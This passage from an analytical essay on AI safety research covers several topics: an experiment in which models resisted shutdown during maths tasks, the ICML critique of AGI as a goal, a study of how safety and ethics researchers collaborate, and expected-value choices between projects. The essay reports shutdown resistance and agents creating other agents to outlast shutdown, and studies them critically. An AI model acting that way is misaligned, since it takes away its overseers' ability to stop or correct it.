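Thorstad also doubts that the problem is serious enough to justify a new reward function. He discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted shutdown 88 to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for OpenAI's o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. If unclear instructions cause most resistance, clearer instructions are a much simpler remedy than a new reward function, so a laboratory should find out the cause first. But none of these tests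 involved serious harm, and a model that complies during a maths exercise might not comply when more is at stake.

Neutrality also doesn't rule out everything an agent might do to outlast its own shutdown. In the discussion of the corrected results, a defender of the proposal concedes that a neutral agent would create other agents if this helped it no matter when it was shut down. It wouldn't go to extra trouble to hide them, and exact copies would be neutral too. After the events at Hugging Face, a laboratory would want to test this with groups of agents.

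Other researchers have also dropped standard axioms to make AI safer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a game in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences and the person can tell it to stop. Non-Archimedean utilities, which let one consideration outweigh any amount of another, violate the continuity axiom.

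### Whether AGI should be the goal

If AGI is a poor thing to forecast, it may also be a poor thing for researchers to aim at. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue this in a position paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- **Illusion of consensus.** People use the same word and assume they share a goal. According to press reports, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI as systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits, which is quite different from OpenAI's public definition.
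- **Supercharging bad science.** When a goal is vague, researchers can interpret almost any result as progress towards it.
- **Presuming value-neutrality.** Researchers present political and ethical choices as purely technical ones.
- **Goal lottery.** A goal becomes popular through money, circumstances or luck rather than merit, as when researchers pursue top benchmark scores because these bring prestige.
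- **Generality debt.** Developers call a system general and put off deciding what it is for.
- **Normalized exclusion.** The people and disciplines that a technology affects have little part in choosing its goals.

They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue several goals by different routes, and include more communities and disciplines in choosing them.

One reply is that a shared goal coordinates research. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that many people want a single vision for the field, and that strong consensus can be crucial, for example in responding to climate change. But while governments that agree to limit global warming can measure the temperature, two teams that agree to build AGI may be working towards different things, so the word coordinates them less than it seems to. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider whether better definitions would solve this,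 and answer that the word now carries too much hype for any definition to control.

Another reply is that developers will pursue AGI whatever academics call their goals. This is true of several large companies, and it is a good reason for safety researchers to study what those companies are building, but not a reason to adopt the same goal. Researchers can forecast when a system will be able to carry out a long cyberattack without deciding whether it would count as AGI. They still need to keep track of how the term is used where contracts or laws depend on it.

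The weakest part of the paper is its fallback proposal that, if the field must have one overarching goal, it should be "supporting and benefiting human beings". This goal is even less specific than AGI, so it conflicts with the paper's first recommendation.

### How far apart safety and ethics are

Several projects in the first table need both people who can test models and people who study how institutions treat those with little power. The first group tends to work in AI safety and the second in AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller measured how often the two communities write papers together.

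They started with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias", then had a language model discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They counted a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if its keywords came from only one list. About 45% were pure safety, 46% were pure ethics and 9% were mixed. They classified authors in a similar way and found that 83% of pairs of co-authors were in the same category.

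Roytburg and Miller interpret the 83% as collaboration between people who work exclusively on one side. But they included only authors with at least two papers, and 51% of those authors counted as mixed, so the figure depends on how they treated links between mixed authors. They also report that cross-field contact relies on a few people, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two communities. When they shuffled the labels at random, this share was still 86.4%, so most of the concentration is unrelated to the split between safety and ethics.

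A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. Pairs of ethics researchers were that close even less often (15.0%), which suggests that the ethics community is itself scattered. The real gap between safety and ethics could be wider, because the study excluded preprints and much alignment work appears only as preprints or on forums.

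The two communities also disagree about priorities. Some ethicists argue that concern about existential risk takes money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to implement. These complaints affect how broadly people want to define "AI safety". A broad definition covers everything from biased hiring software to the loss of human control, while a narrow one covers mainly severe accidents and systems that escape control.

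Supporters of the wide definition can point out that the same methods often help with both kinds of harm. Those who prefer the narrow one worry that a company could keep a promise to spend more on safety by relabelling its spam filters as safety work. Roytburg and Miller favour combining the fields and claim that "a truly safe system must be just". This seems too strong, since a system could obey every shutdown request and still treat job applicants unfairly. A funder can avoid much of the dispute by allocating money to work on specific harms instead of to "safety".

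Roytburg and Miller also propose a shared benchmark that would require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat social groups fairly. The benchmark should report the two results separately, because in a combined score an excellent result on one could hide a failure on the other.

### Deciding when unsure which concept is right

Sorting shows whether a project gains or loses value but not by how much, and a project that has lost half its value may still be better than one that has gained a little. A laboratory also has to choose before anyone knows which concept is right. Suppose it can fund one of three projects, with the following invented values:

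| Project | Value if the old concept is right | Value if the revised concept is right |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems about maximizers | 10 | 2 |
| Incident investigation | 6 | 6 |
| Multi-agent testing | 3 | 8 |

If *p* is the probability that the revised concept is right, the expected values are 10 − 8*p* for the theorems, 6 for investigating incidents and 3 + 5*p* for multi-agent testing. The theorems are the best choice when *p* is below 0.5, and multi-agent testing is the best when *p* is above 0.6. Between 0.5 and 0.6, investigating incidents is the best choice, although it would not be if the laboratory knew whether the revised concept was right. A real laboratory would usually fund more than one project, since the tenth researcher on a project tends to add less than the first.

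The calculation also shows the value of settling the question before choosing a project. At *p* = 0.5, the best choice has an expected value of 6. If an experiment could settle the question first, the laboratory would choose the theorems half the time and multi-agent testing half the time, for an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9. The experiment would therefore be worth up to 3, half the expected value of the best project without it. The test for preferential gaps described earlier is such an experiment, though no single test is likely to settle the question.

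In this method, the laboratory uses expected utility as advice for a small decision in which it can compare the options. A critic of the maximizer might find that odd, but the laboratory doesn't have to believe that machines will follow expected utility.

Moving researchers from a well-understood threat to a vague one can slow their work. People who work on containing AI agents know what an escape looks like and can tell whether a safeguard stopped it, while someone who starts work on gradual disempowerment first has to decide what to measure. If a containment researcher has an 80% chance of producing something useful within a year and a disempowerment researcher has a 20% chance, the move is worthwhile only if success on disempowerment would be more than four times as valuable.

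A laboratory that always followed this rule would learn little about vague threats, so they would stay vague, much as housework stayed out of theories of work in Dorothy Smith's example. The laboratory could instead start by funding two people for six months to develop a measure. To study dependence on AI, for instance, they could plant errors in the work of AI agents and record how many the staff catch, then repeat the test a year later. If they can't develop a usable measure, they return to their previous work and the laboratory has lost one year of a researcher's time.

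### Critiques that change no project

Many critiques identify a real assumption, explain where it came from, and end by calling for more perspectives. A laboratory can agree with such a critique, perhaps appoint an advisory panel, and continue with the same projects. The ICML paper's third recommendation is close to this kind of critique, because it asks researchers to include users, data annotators and other disciplines but doesn't name a project that should stop or a decision these people should make. The second is more specific, because it suggests taking computing power from the pursuit of AGI and spreading it across other goals.

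A call for more perspectives may be the right first step when nobody yet knows which project is at fault. After that, the critic should be able to name a project, the change it needs, the drawbacks of that change, and a result that would show the change was a mistake. Thornley's criticism of completeness meets this standard because it led to a reward function and an experiment that could have failed.

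A critic concerned about data labelers could likewise propose a specific change instead of asking a laboratory to value their perspective. The laboratory could pay labelers for an hour a week to report rating instructions that are impossible to follow, and require a manager to correct or defend each one. If labelers still disagreed about the same instructions six months later, the laboratory could spend the money on something else.
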